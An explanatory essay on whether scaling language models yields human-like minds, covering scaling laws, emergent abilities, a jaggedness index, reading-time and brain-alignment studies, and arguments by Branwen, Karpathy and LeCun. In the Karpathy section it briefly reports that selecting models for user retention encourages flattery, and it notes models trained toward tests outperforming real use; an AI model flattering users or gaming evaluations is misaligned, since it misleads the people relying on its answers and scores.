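# Will scaling AI produce human-like minds? The expectation and its effects on timelines and policy

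## What scaling is, and why some expect it to produce human-like minds

In artificial intelligence (AI), scaling means improving a system by using more computing power, more data and a larger model. It has driven much of the progress since 2020 in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many researchers and investors expect scaling to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match people on most or all cognitive tasks. Some also expect a large enough model to develop a mind like ours, with abilities that arrive together much as they do in a person. People often treat these two expectations as one, but the difference matters for forecasts of when AGI will arrive and for laws that regulate AI based on the computing power behind it.

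### How a language model learns

An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training begins with text, mostly from the internet. Software cuts the text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that token's probability. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens.

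Researchers measure the error by a quantity called the loss. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, and researchers average it over text the model did not see in training. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero.

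This first stage, pretraining, produces a model that can continue any text but is a poor assistant. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good replies. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This method works best for mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used across all these stages, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

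### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a measured regularity by which the loss falls as computing power, data or model size grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell along smooth curves, some of them spanning more than seven orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network (deep and narrow, or shallow and wide) made little difference. For training compute the curve has this form:

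L(C) = (C₀ / C)^a

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how the software cuts it into tokens, and a is an exponent that Kaplan and colleagues put at about 0.05. The formula applies when the model size is well chosen for the compute budget and data do not run short. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute.

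Later researchers revised both the exponents and the best division of a budget between model size and data. The general pattern has proved useful for longer. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but also cite cases where simple ones break down. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the upper end of their curves but noted that the curves must level off before the loss reaches zero.

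Loss does not directly measure ability, though, and a model can gain an important ability while its loss hardly changes. Gwern Branwen gives an example in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay he wrote after the release of GPT-3. One model picks "he" or "she" at random when a sentence calls for a pronoun, and another always picks correctly. Any reader would see the difference at once, but their average error differs by less than 0.02 bits per character because pronouns are a small part of text. The formula also has no term for arithmetic, planning or knowing when to stop.

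### The dispute over sudden abilities

Even when the loss falls smoothly, some abilities seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition, and the score rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores.

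One of their cases counts against the sceptics of scaling. GPT-3 failed a test called Word in Context, in which the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the cause was the network's design or its training. But greater scale was later enough to bring Google's PaLM, a model of broadly the same design with 540 billion parameters, above chance.

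*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced most of the jumps to how researchers mark the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if all five digits are right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores about 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Steady progress on single digits therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score for whole sums. When Schaeffer and colleagues marked the same GPT-3 answers by the number of wrong digits, the improvement was gradual, and when they added more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

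That is good evidence that many leaps result from how the tasks are scored, but it does not account for everything. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on such tasks improves before the score does, and noted that this improvement does not predict where the score will rise. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism and still reports discontinuous changes inside small networks.

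The dispute settles less for forecasters than either side might hope. Someone who needs a correct five-digit sum needs all five digits to be right, and a smooth curve for a task helps only after somebody has thought of the task and measured it on smaller models. The overall loss does not show progress on individual tasks. A comment in *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, evidently by Branwen, suggests that the smooth total is an average over hundreds or thousands of separate small breakthroughs.

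### Human-level and human-like

A system is human-level on a task if it performs as well as people do, by whatever means. It is human-like if it resembles people in how it acquires, combines and uses its abilities, including the mistakes it makes. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) calls the two properties "logically independent". A pocket calculator multiplies far better than any person, but it is not human-like because it does nothing else that a person does. A program that learned subtraction from a few lessons, forgot to borrow, and made the same mistakes as a seven-year-old would be quite human-like but well below the level of an adult.

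Most definitions of AGI specify only how well a system must perform. OpenAI's charter, as Subasioglu and Subasioglu report, requires that a system "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind grade systems from "Emerging", on a par with an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", better than everyone. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly ties the term to profits of more than 100 billion dollars, a criterion unrelated to minds. Subasioglu and Subasioglu want to define AGI by a system's internal organisation instead. They would require, for example, that it combine the senses in a shared representation and revise its knowledge without retraining.

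Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects to the term "human-level". He argues that people differ too much to serve as a fixed standard and that human competence is fitted to the tasks people happen to face, so calling a system general means little without specifying the tasks and resources. This demands more precision than everyday usage will provide, but it addresses a real problem, since two people who both say scaling will reach AGI may disagree about almost everything else.

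### From lower loss to a human-like mind

The strong scaling view holds that scaling current methods, with minor changes, is enough to reach AGI. The expectation of human-like minds needs a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The loss falls predictably as computing power, data and model size grow.
2. People wrote the text, so predicting it well requires modelling what produced it, including facts, reasoning and the minds of the writers.
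3. A large enough model will therefore acquire the human set of abilities.
4. Computing power grows at a known rate, so its trend gives the date of human-like AI.

The predictable fall in the loss has the best evidence, much of it from Kaplan and colleagues, but it could still stop if developers run out of training data. *Will scaling work?* (2023), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is a debate between an invented Believer and an invented Skeptic. The Skeptic estimates that training a model that could write a scientific paper would take 10^35 FLOP of compute and about 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist, but admits that the estimate is rough. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get around the shortage by training models on data from their own interactions, in simulation and in the world.

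Branwen makes the fullest case that good prediction requires understanding, which he calls the pretraining thesis. He says a network first learns the frequencies of letters, then spelling, then which words go together, then grammar, with each stage lowering the loss by less than the one before. The last errors to remain are the ones that matter most to a reader, such as a character who is dead on one page and talking on the next, or ice cream that melts in a freezer. To remove them, a model has to get causes, physical facts and people's motives right, so Branwen writes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction". Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, similarly argued in an interview transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) that a network learning to predict the next word across many texts is learning a model of the world.

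The argument's weak point is the word "ideal", since no model predicts perfectly. Branwen lists ways training could stall before a model reaches understanding, such as the model storing ever more facts and surface patterns. He admits that the thesis had long felt to him like a magic trick, and that he changed his mind because GPT-3 worked. Better prediction also would not guarantee a human-like mind. Just as an almanac predicts the tides without resembling the sea, a network might predict what people write by means that have little in common with how they think.

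The argument also requires scaling to produce all human abilities, in something like the human combination. Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis is that ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as networks grow, much as the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, put it more bluntly in May 2022: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" (quoted in, among others, Gary Marcus's *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, 2025). De Freitas was writing about what engineers had left to do, and did not claim there that the result would resemble a person.

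Sutskever's best-known argument is also about level of ability. In March 2023 Patel asked him whether a system that learns to predict people could ever surpass them. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, and that the model might extrapolate to such a person even if none exists. If he is right, learning to predict human text does not limit a system to human ability. But it also does not guarantee a human-like mix of strengths and weaknesses, since a system could surpass every real person in some respects and not in others. Researchers call a mix that is markedly unlike a human's "jaggedness".

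The Skeptic in Patel's 2023 debate goes further and claims that models already beat people at predicting the next token. GPT-4 was clearly not a complete human mind, so this is a partial counterexample to Branwen, who had written that a model as good as people at prediction would have to understand everything. It is only partial because Branwen required the model to do as well as a person on every string of text. A model can predict better on average by knowing more names and dates while doing worse on the rare passages that need thought. Branwen's claim therefore survives, but the average loss cannot show whether a model meets his condition.

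Genewein and colleagues report that the compute of the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Ten more years of that growth would multiply it by about a million, which on the 2020 formula would halve the loss. This calculation predicts when the loss would halve, but not when a model would have a human-like mind. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a proof that text prediction leads to intelligence in the limit does not establish when a model will get close enough, so enthusiasts have to rely on the observation that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. Branwen asks himself what future, larger models would learn, and answers, "I don't know." At the end of his debate, Patel gives his own judgement, a 70% chance of AGI by 2040.

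### Three expectations

The disagreement about scaling is often told as one between believers and sceptics. At least three positions are in play.

Branwen comes closest to expecting human-like minds. He writes that large networks become "more powerful, more generalizable, more human-like", and cites studies from 2020 and earlier in which bigger image networks made more human-like errors and language networks came to match brain activity better. These studies are the right kind of evidence because they measure similarity to humans and not just performance, but the models they tested are now very old.

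One can also expect scaling to produce powerful minds that are unlike ours. Much recent work is compatible with this position without defending it by name. Chen and colleagues, whose *Nature* article Subasioglu and Subasioglu discuss, argue that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence, and that performance rather than mechanism should decide the question. Genewein and colleagues treat AGI as a stage on a continuum of capability and stress the advantages that only digital systems have. They calculate that if the trends of the last decade held for another ten years, then for every copy of a model developers can run today, they could run more copies than there are people on Earth. No human mind has had this advantage, and it does not depend on whether each copy thinks as we do.

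The remaining position is that scaling will fail because AI lacks something that people have. Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the field, argues that scale improved word prediction, which is different from comprehension, and that the scaling laws are observations that may not hold. In February 2025 he concluded that pure scaling had failed, citing invented facts and elementary mistakes in the newest models. Events since then are evidence against a low ceiling on capability. Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch of AI runs, many with machine-checkable proofs, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks.

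Results like these are hard to reconcile with the view that the systems cannot get far without human ingredients. They do not favor either of the other two positions, because a powerful mind of either kind could have produced them. They also do not quite refute Marcus's claim, which was about *pure* scaling, because the systems of 2026 were developed using more than scaling.

### How "scaling" has widened since 2024

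Until 2024, "scaling" mostly meant building a bigger model and training it on more text. That year OpenAI reported that its o1 model's answers also improved with more reinforcement learning and with more computing at the time of use, which lets a model write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, soon presented computing at the time of use as the next thing to scale. Marcus, who quotes him, agreed that it would help for a while on some kinds of problems.

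Both are scaling in the sense that more computing gives better results. But they do not follow from the 2020 laws, which concern text prediction, and they involve choices that a compute figure leaves out, such as the design of the tasks a model practises on. In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that developers take inspiration for these tasks from the tests they want a new model to do well on. He thought this, together with poor generalisation, could explain why models do better in tests than in real use. A rising score may therefore reflect more computing, practice aimed at the test, or both, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each contributed.

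The way progress is counted adds to the difficulty. Genewein and colleagues combine hardware that improves 1.5-fold a year, spending that grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms that become three times as efficient, and round the product down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". This makes sense for estimating what developers will be able to run, but it is less useful for testing the strong scaling view, because better algorithms are new ideas, if mostly small ones, and the combined figure counts them as growth in compute. Patel's 70% forecast likewise covers scaling, algorithmic progress and better hardware together.

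Believers can therefore credit nearly any success to scale, and critics can call nearly any addition the missing ingredient. In 2023 Sutskever expected the paradigm to go very far, though he doubted that AGI would take exactly that form. But by late 2025 he was calling 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and the years from 2026 on another age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). A cleaner test of scaling alone would keep the training method the same and vary only the amount of computing and data, as Kaplan and colleagues did. To be relevant to human-like minds, it would also have to compare how the resulting models and people learn and where they fail.

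## Whether larger models become more like people

Researchers have carried out parts of that test by comparing models of different sizes with people on how long readers look at each word, on recordings of brain activity and on mistakes with pictures. Larger models are more like people on some of these measures and less like them on others, sometimes within a single experiment. Jaggedness, the best-known difference between AI systems and people, has been measured the least.

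### Putting a number on jaggedness

*Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, describes a test in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are small. The answer is 190 whatever their size, yet every model tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals. Newer models may well no longer make this mistake. The essay argues more broadly that in people one skill often predicts similar skills, which is why we trust exams, and that this inference fails for AI.

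Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure the unevenness. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which says how widely people's scores spread. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails the average person. They clip it at a limit C, for instance 3, so that one enormous superhuman score cannot swamp the rest:

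z = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

J = √( Σ(z − z̄)² / N )

A model has an index of 0 if it is equally far above people at everything, or equally far below them. The Google DeepMind paper works through an example with two Gemini models and two tests: AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to require human-like learning.

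| | AIME 2025 | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | | 64.2% (22.8%) | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, and its puzzle score is −1.02. Their average is 0.49, and each score is about 1.50 from it, so the index is 1.50. The newer model improved more on the puzzles than on the mathematics, which lowered its index to 0.91.

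Two tasks cannot establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues offer them only to illustrate the method. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the scores, so replacing one test could reverse the result. The baselines also come from different groups, since people who take the AIME are much better at mathematics than most. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would make their indices about 2.0 and 1.3.

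More fundamentally, the index can fall without models becoming more like people. A model with full marks on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47, so models that approach full marks will move towards that value however they work internally. Clipping has a similar effect, since a system three standard deviations above people at one task and thirty above at another gets an index of 0.

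The index still serves the paper's purpose of warning users and regulators about spikes and gaps. Morris and colleagues, like the policy researcher Helen Toner in her argument about forecasts, expect the unevenness to last, though they allow that it could be temporary. Nobody has yet calculated the index over a broad set of tasks for a long series of models, so it does not show whether scaling makes the profile more even.

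### Reading times

Reading offers a more direct comparison, because readers, like language models, predict upcoming words. People look longer at words they did not expect. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word was for a model by its surprisal, the model's loss on that word. If the model's predictions resemble a reader's, its surprisal should help predict how long the reader looks at each word.

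For some years, better models predicted reading times more accurately, but then the relationship reversed. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. They used the reading times of 181 people who read short stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. They first predicted these times from simple facts such as word length, then added a model's surprisal and measured how much the prediction improved. In all three families, the improvement was smaller with each larger model.

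Much of the error came from nouns, adjectives and names. Large models train on so many names that they predict most of them easily, whereas human readers slow down at them. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that the expectations of most models of contemporary size began to diverge from those of people after about two billion tokens of training. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out the presence of the test passages in the training data as the cause.

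It goes too far to conclude that large models read less and less like us. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, suggest that eye movements follow very simple statistics, such as how often one word comes straight after another. They followed three families of models through training and compared each model's surprisal with word-pair frequencies and two sets of eye-tracking data. The more closely a model's surprisal matched the word-pair frequencies, the better it predicted reading times, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.99 depending on the family and the measure.

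Their explanation is that a reader's eyes usually stay on a word for less than a quarter of a second, so the brain has to start planning the next eye movement before it has finished working out what the sentence means. Eye movements therefore depend on a rough guess. A large model's predictions draw on the whole passage, so they match this guess poorly, even if they resemble what the reader understands a moment later.

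Direct evidence supports that last possibility. The N400 is a brain response that electrodes on the scalp pick up about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a word appears, and it reflects how well the word fits the meaning of what came before. In *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, Michaelov and Bergen (2026) tested one family of models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on four sets of reading times and on N400 data from nine studies. Past two billion training tokens, larger models predicted reading times worse and the N400 better. More training data had the same two effects.

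This is some of the best support for Branwen's claim that better prediction leads towards understanding. As a model learns which words follow which, its predictions come to resemble readers' eye movements, and as its text becomes more coherent, they come to resemble a later stage of comprehension. But the resemblance is limited to one number per word, and a model could get that number right through a different process from the brain's.

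Even the decline for reading times is less general than it looked. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models from scratch on the same 30 billion tokens, varying only their size, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The largest model improved the prediction of total reading time more than twice as much as the smallest on a translated detective novel, but less than a third as much on encyclopaedia-style passages. On news reports, a mid-sized model with 160 million parameters did best. Zhu and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about scale from a single collection of texts, and much of the earlier literature relied on one or two.

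### Brain recordings

Researchers who compare models with brain scans also disagree about whether larger models match people better or worse, and much of the disagreement comes from their methods. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, tested the same three model families as the reading study on scans of 78 people listening to stories. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. The larger models predicted the scan data less accurately. The same happened on a smaller set of scans of people reading short passages, although the effect was no longer statistically significant when Lin and Schuler averaged the scans across people.

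Lin and Schuler also cite studies with the opposite result, in which larger models predicted brain activity better. Those studies used the model's internal vectors, the long lists of numbers into which it turns each piece of text, rather than surprisal. They then used a statistical procedure to find the combination of these numbers that best matched the scans. This test is easier to pass because the information only has to be somewhere in the model, whereas a test based on surprisal requires the model's own expectations to be like a person's. The procedure also has more numbers to work with in a larger model, which may give that model an advantage that has little to do with thinking like a person.

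In vision, the effect of size also depends on which of a network's internal numbers are used. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports on attempts to work out from brain signals what picture a person was seeing, using networks trained on images. Larger networks did not reliably help when the signals were matched to the final layer, but decoding improved steadily with size when the best intermediate layer was used instead.

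*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) gives a reason to distrust scores of similarity between models and brains in general. Very different vision models matched human visual cortex about equally well. On one of the two measures, the best models predicted a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain did, or better. If a score can rate a model as more similar to a person's brain than another human brain is, it cannot be measuring everything we mean by similarity.

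### Seeing like a person

Vision research has the longest record on this question. In the mid-2010s, networks that named objects in photographs more accurately also better predicted how neurons respond in inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain important for recognising objects. Many neuroscientists hoped that better AI would keep producing better models of the brain. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that it no longer did. On a widely used benchmark, the match improved until networks named about 70% of the test images correctly, at which point they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks matched the neurons less well. In a separate comparison of several hundred networks, EVA-02, a 2023 network that beats people at naming objects, matched the neurons no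 better than a 2019 network.

Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that help them recognise what is in it, and compared these with the parts networks rely on. Here too, the similarity rose with accuracy and then dropped steeply. The most accurate networks often used backgrounds, textures or even watermarks. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) also reports a difference from people in models that describe scenes in words. It found that recent models make fewer errors of every kind, but that one kind remains significant, which is that they sometimes base a description on different regions of the image than people do.

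Comparisons of ready-made networks mix up size with design and training data. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this by training more than 600 networks themselves under controlled conditions. They scored each network on how well it predicted neurons in several visual areas, and on whether it confused the same objects that primates confuse. A perfect match scores 1. With c for training compute in units of 10¹³ FLOP, their curves are:

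Behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 c^(−0.06)

Neurons: S = 0.48 − 0.55 c^(−0.16)

The behavioural curve keeps rising with compute, while the neural curve levels off at 0.48. A thousandfold increase in compute, from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, would raise the behavioural score from 0.39 to 0.60 but the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.46. Even the behavioural score rises slowly, and on this formula it would take around 10³² FLOP to reach 0.9, though a small change in the exponent would shift that estimate by a factor of ten or more.

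Gokce and Schrimpf find that the match to neurons levels off, whereas Linsley and colleagues find that it falls. The newest networks in the second study differ from the older ones in much more than size, which may explain the different results. Neither study gives reason to expect that larger networks of the same kind will become better models of the visual brain. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, an earlier paper from 2023, attributes more human-like behaviour in some perceptual experiments to scale, but also reports a worsening match to visual cortex.

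The tests of 2026 include models that people use. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compares how models and people group the elements of a picture. Of 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the human observers. Only four of those 34 agreed with people's errors as closely as people agree with one another, and the other 30 reached a median of 78% of that level. Size does not seem to explain the difference. GPT-5-Nano, the smallest model in its group, outdid the best of the simpler image networks. CLIP and SigLIP both learn from images with captions, yet CLIP came close to the human pattern of errors at human-level accuracy, while SigLIP was more accurate but shared little of the pattern.

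A model can also outperform people at a task without judging the way they do. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) describes a test of 19 models. In June 2026 the best models did about as well as people in their twenties and thirties, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 beat the young adults' average. Yet some models favoured one answer more strongly than any human participant did, and a model's stated confidence was only weakly related to whether it was right.

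### Resemblance by other routes

Researchers can also make a model more like people by training it on human choices instead of enlarging it. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained a Llama language model with 70 billion parameters on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models did.

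Critics, among them the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, replied that predicting people's behavior well does not explain how they think. In a memory test, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Centaur's success is evidence that a language model can reproduce a great deal of human decision-making, but it is weak evidence about scaling, because the likeness came from training on human choices and did not extend to the memory test, which was outside that training.

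In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported an internal structure in language models that resembles a global workspace. The term comes from a theory of consciousness in which specialised processes in the brain share information by making it available to all the others at once. A similarity in organisation is closer to what people mean by a human-like mind than a similarity in reading times. But a shared workspace would be useful to any system that has to combine many skills, so brains and networks could have arrived at it separately. Unless the structure becomes stronger as models grow, it isn't evidence that scaling makes them more like people.

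### Which resemblances grow

Sorted by what researchers measured, the findings on scale contradict each other less than they first seem to.

| Kind of resemblance | With greater scale |
|---|---|
| Brain response to a word's meaning, the N400 (Michaelov and Bergen) | Grows after about two billion tokens |
| Which objects a network confuses (Gokce and Schrimpf) | Grows slowly |
| Brain activity predicted from internal vectors (studies cited by Lin and Schuler) | Grows, but the test is easy to pass |
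| Reading times (Oh and Schuler; Zhu and colleagues) | Mostly shrinks in English; depends on the text in Chinese |
| Brain activity predicted from surprisal (Lin and Schuler) | Shrinks |
| Neurons in visual cortex (Gokce and Schrimpf; Linsley and colleagues) | Levels off or shrinks |
| Parts of an image used for recognition (Linsley and colleagues) | Grows, then shrinks in the most accurate networks |
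| Evenness of abilities (Morris and colleagues) | Unknown |

Larger models generally reach more human-like conclusions, but they are less reliably human-like in how they reach them. This is a rough rule, and the two rows on brain activity show how much the result depends on the method. Most of the models are small by the standards of 2026, and the largest in the language studies has 66 billion parameters. The models in those studies learned almost entirely by predicting text, so the results don't show how reinforcement learning affects human-likeness.

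### Animals and ghosts

In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy attributes the divergence to the pressures that shape each kind of intelligence. Evolution shaped animals to survive in a dangerous physical world and among rivals and allies of their own kind. It gave them fear, curiosity and a drive for status, as well as general abilities, because an animal that fails badly at any one task may die. An LLM first learns to imitate human text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving particular kinds of problem, and companies select the versions that keep users coming back, which encourages flattery. Developers don't discard a model for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", so such gaps can persist. Karpathy had earlier called LLMs "ghosts" or "spirits" to distinguish them from animals, and he thinks people who picture them as animals will predict their behavior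 badly.

One objection is that a system that learns by imitating human writing should pick up human concepts, habits and mistakes, while an animal's brain has no such link to ours. Karpathy grants much of this when he says that LLMs remain rooted in animal intelligence through the human artifacts they digest, which is why he compares them to ghosts rather than aliens.

The reading studies complicate both the explanation and the objection. Their models had no reinforcement learning and no users to please, yet learning to imitate text was enough to make their expectations drift away from those of readers. This is probably because a model learns from millions of writers, while each reader has seen only a tiny share of what they wrote. A model that gets better at predicting everyone's text will at some point expect names and phrases that no single person would, even though the text it produces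 can sound human.

The evidence better supports Karpathy's broader claim, that the training objective matters more than the material a mind is made of. CLIP and SigLIP have different objectives and ended up with different error patterns. Linsley and colleagues also reversed part of the divergence they had found by training networks to name objects while relying on the same parts of the image as people. These networks made more human-like decisions and matched the neurons better. Networks of this kind could therefore become more human-like, but developers had to train them specifically for that.

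His account of jaggedness is still mostly conjecture. If rewards for particular tasks create the spikes, a pretrained model should become more uneven during reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest the same possibility, and also that more varied pretraining data might make the profile more even. They propose testing this by calculating the index at successive stages of a model's development.

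## A four-year-old's experience against a language model's text

Karpathy traces the differences between animals and language models to the pressures that shaped them, while Yann LeCun starts from what each takes in. LeCun built the convolutional neural network, a design still used in phone cameras and medical scanners, in the late 1980s and later spent 12 years at Meta as its chief AI scientist. In July 2026, he told an audience in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). An article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, gives the calculation behind this claim, which he repeated in November 2026.

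### The calculation

A typical LLM, LeCun says, learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the text on the public internet. A token takes up about three bytes:

20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

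LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 100 terabytes of data through sight alone, roughly as much as an LLM gets from more text than anyone could read in thousands of years. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He argues that text records a narrow and abstract part of what people know, and that a model trained only on text lacks a sound intuition for space, causes and physical objects.

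These figures are uncertain because they depend on an assumed data rate for the optic nerve. In a 2023 version, quoted in Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’*, LeCun assumed 20 megabytes a second, ten times the rate in the 2026 version. He concluded that a two-year-old had taken in 600 terabytes, 30 times the training text of an LLM at the time. At 20 megabytes a second, the four-year-old in the 2026 version would have taken in about 1,150 terabytes, which would no longer match the figure for the internet.

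A bigger problem is that bytes measure how much data a channel carries, which can be very different from how much there is to learn from it. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier. By LeCun's count, a child who stares at a blank ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, the same amount of data as 2.4 billion tokens of text, or something like 20,000 books.

LeCun is aware of this and considers it an advantage. In the 2023 post that Business Today quotes, he rated video above text for learning because it is so repetitive. He has a point, since a system that learns by prediction needs predictable data. A child sees thousands of times, from many angles, that a cup hides whatever is behind it, and could learn from this that objects are solid and stay where they are. But if repetition makes the data valuable, the number of terabytes is a poor measure of that value.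 And for many subjects, a page that somebody wrote after years of experience may well teach more per byte than the experience itself.

Children born blind are good evidence that the 115 terabytes of visual data in the calculation are not what makes a four-year-old clever. They receive little or nothing through the optic nerve, yet they learn to speak, reason and find their way around, with delays in some skills but no general loss of intelligence. They can still hear, touch and move, so they are not evidence that text alone is enough.

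Two of LeCun's claims about training data are also in tension. In the 2023 post he wrote that people and animals become smart with far less training data than AI systems, but also that a two-year-old has seen more data than an LLM. Both can be true if he is counting different things, because a child hears far fewer words than a model reads but takes in far more visual data. In that case, the child clearly manages with less data only for language. According to 林's *楊立昆再潑LLM冷水*, LeCun drew a similar contrast in a December 2025 debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind. He said that a person would need 500,000 years to read what an LLM trains on, while a child learns to pour water and clear a table in 16,000 hours, and that no LLM can wash the dishes.

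LeCun's conclusion about text alone also applies to fewer systems now, because developers train leading models on images, sound and video too. Google said in 2023 that it had built Gemini for several kinds of data from the start. LeCun does not think this solves the problem, because most such models still learn by predicting raw data in full detail.

LeCun's argument depends on what he means by human-level. He grants that LLMs are very good at writing code and will become more useful. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* describes a post in which he cites a saying based on the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is what you do when you don't know. By that standard, a machine could outdo people at every written task it had practised and still not count as intelligent. His claim is about human-like learning, so a high score on a familiar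 kind of task does not refute it.

### Imitation and experience

The objection is stronger when it concerns how systems learn rather than how much data they receive. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with Patel that an LLM learns what a person would say next, whereas an animal acts, finds out what happens and adjusts. An animal that expects a branch to hold, for example, learns from its mistake when the branch breaks. He said an LLM in use gets no such correction, because it has no goal that would make one outcome better than another and it does not change when events turn out differently. He doubted that even infants learn mainly by imitation, and said he sees them trying a lot of things out.

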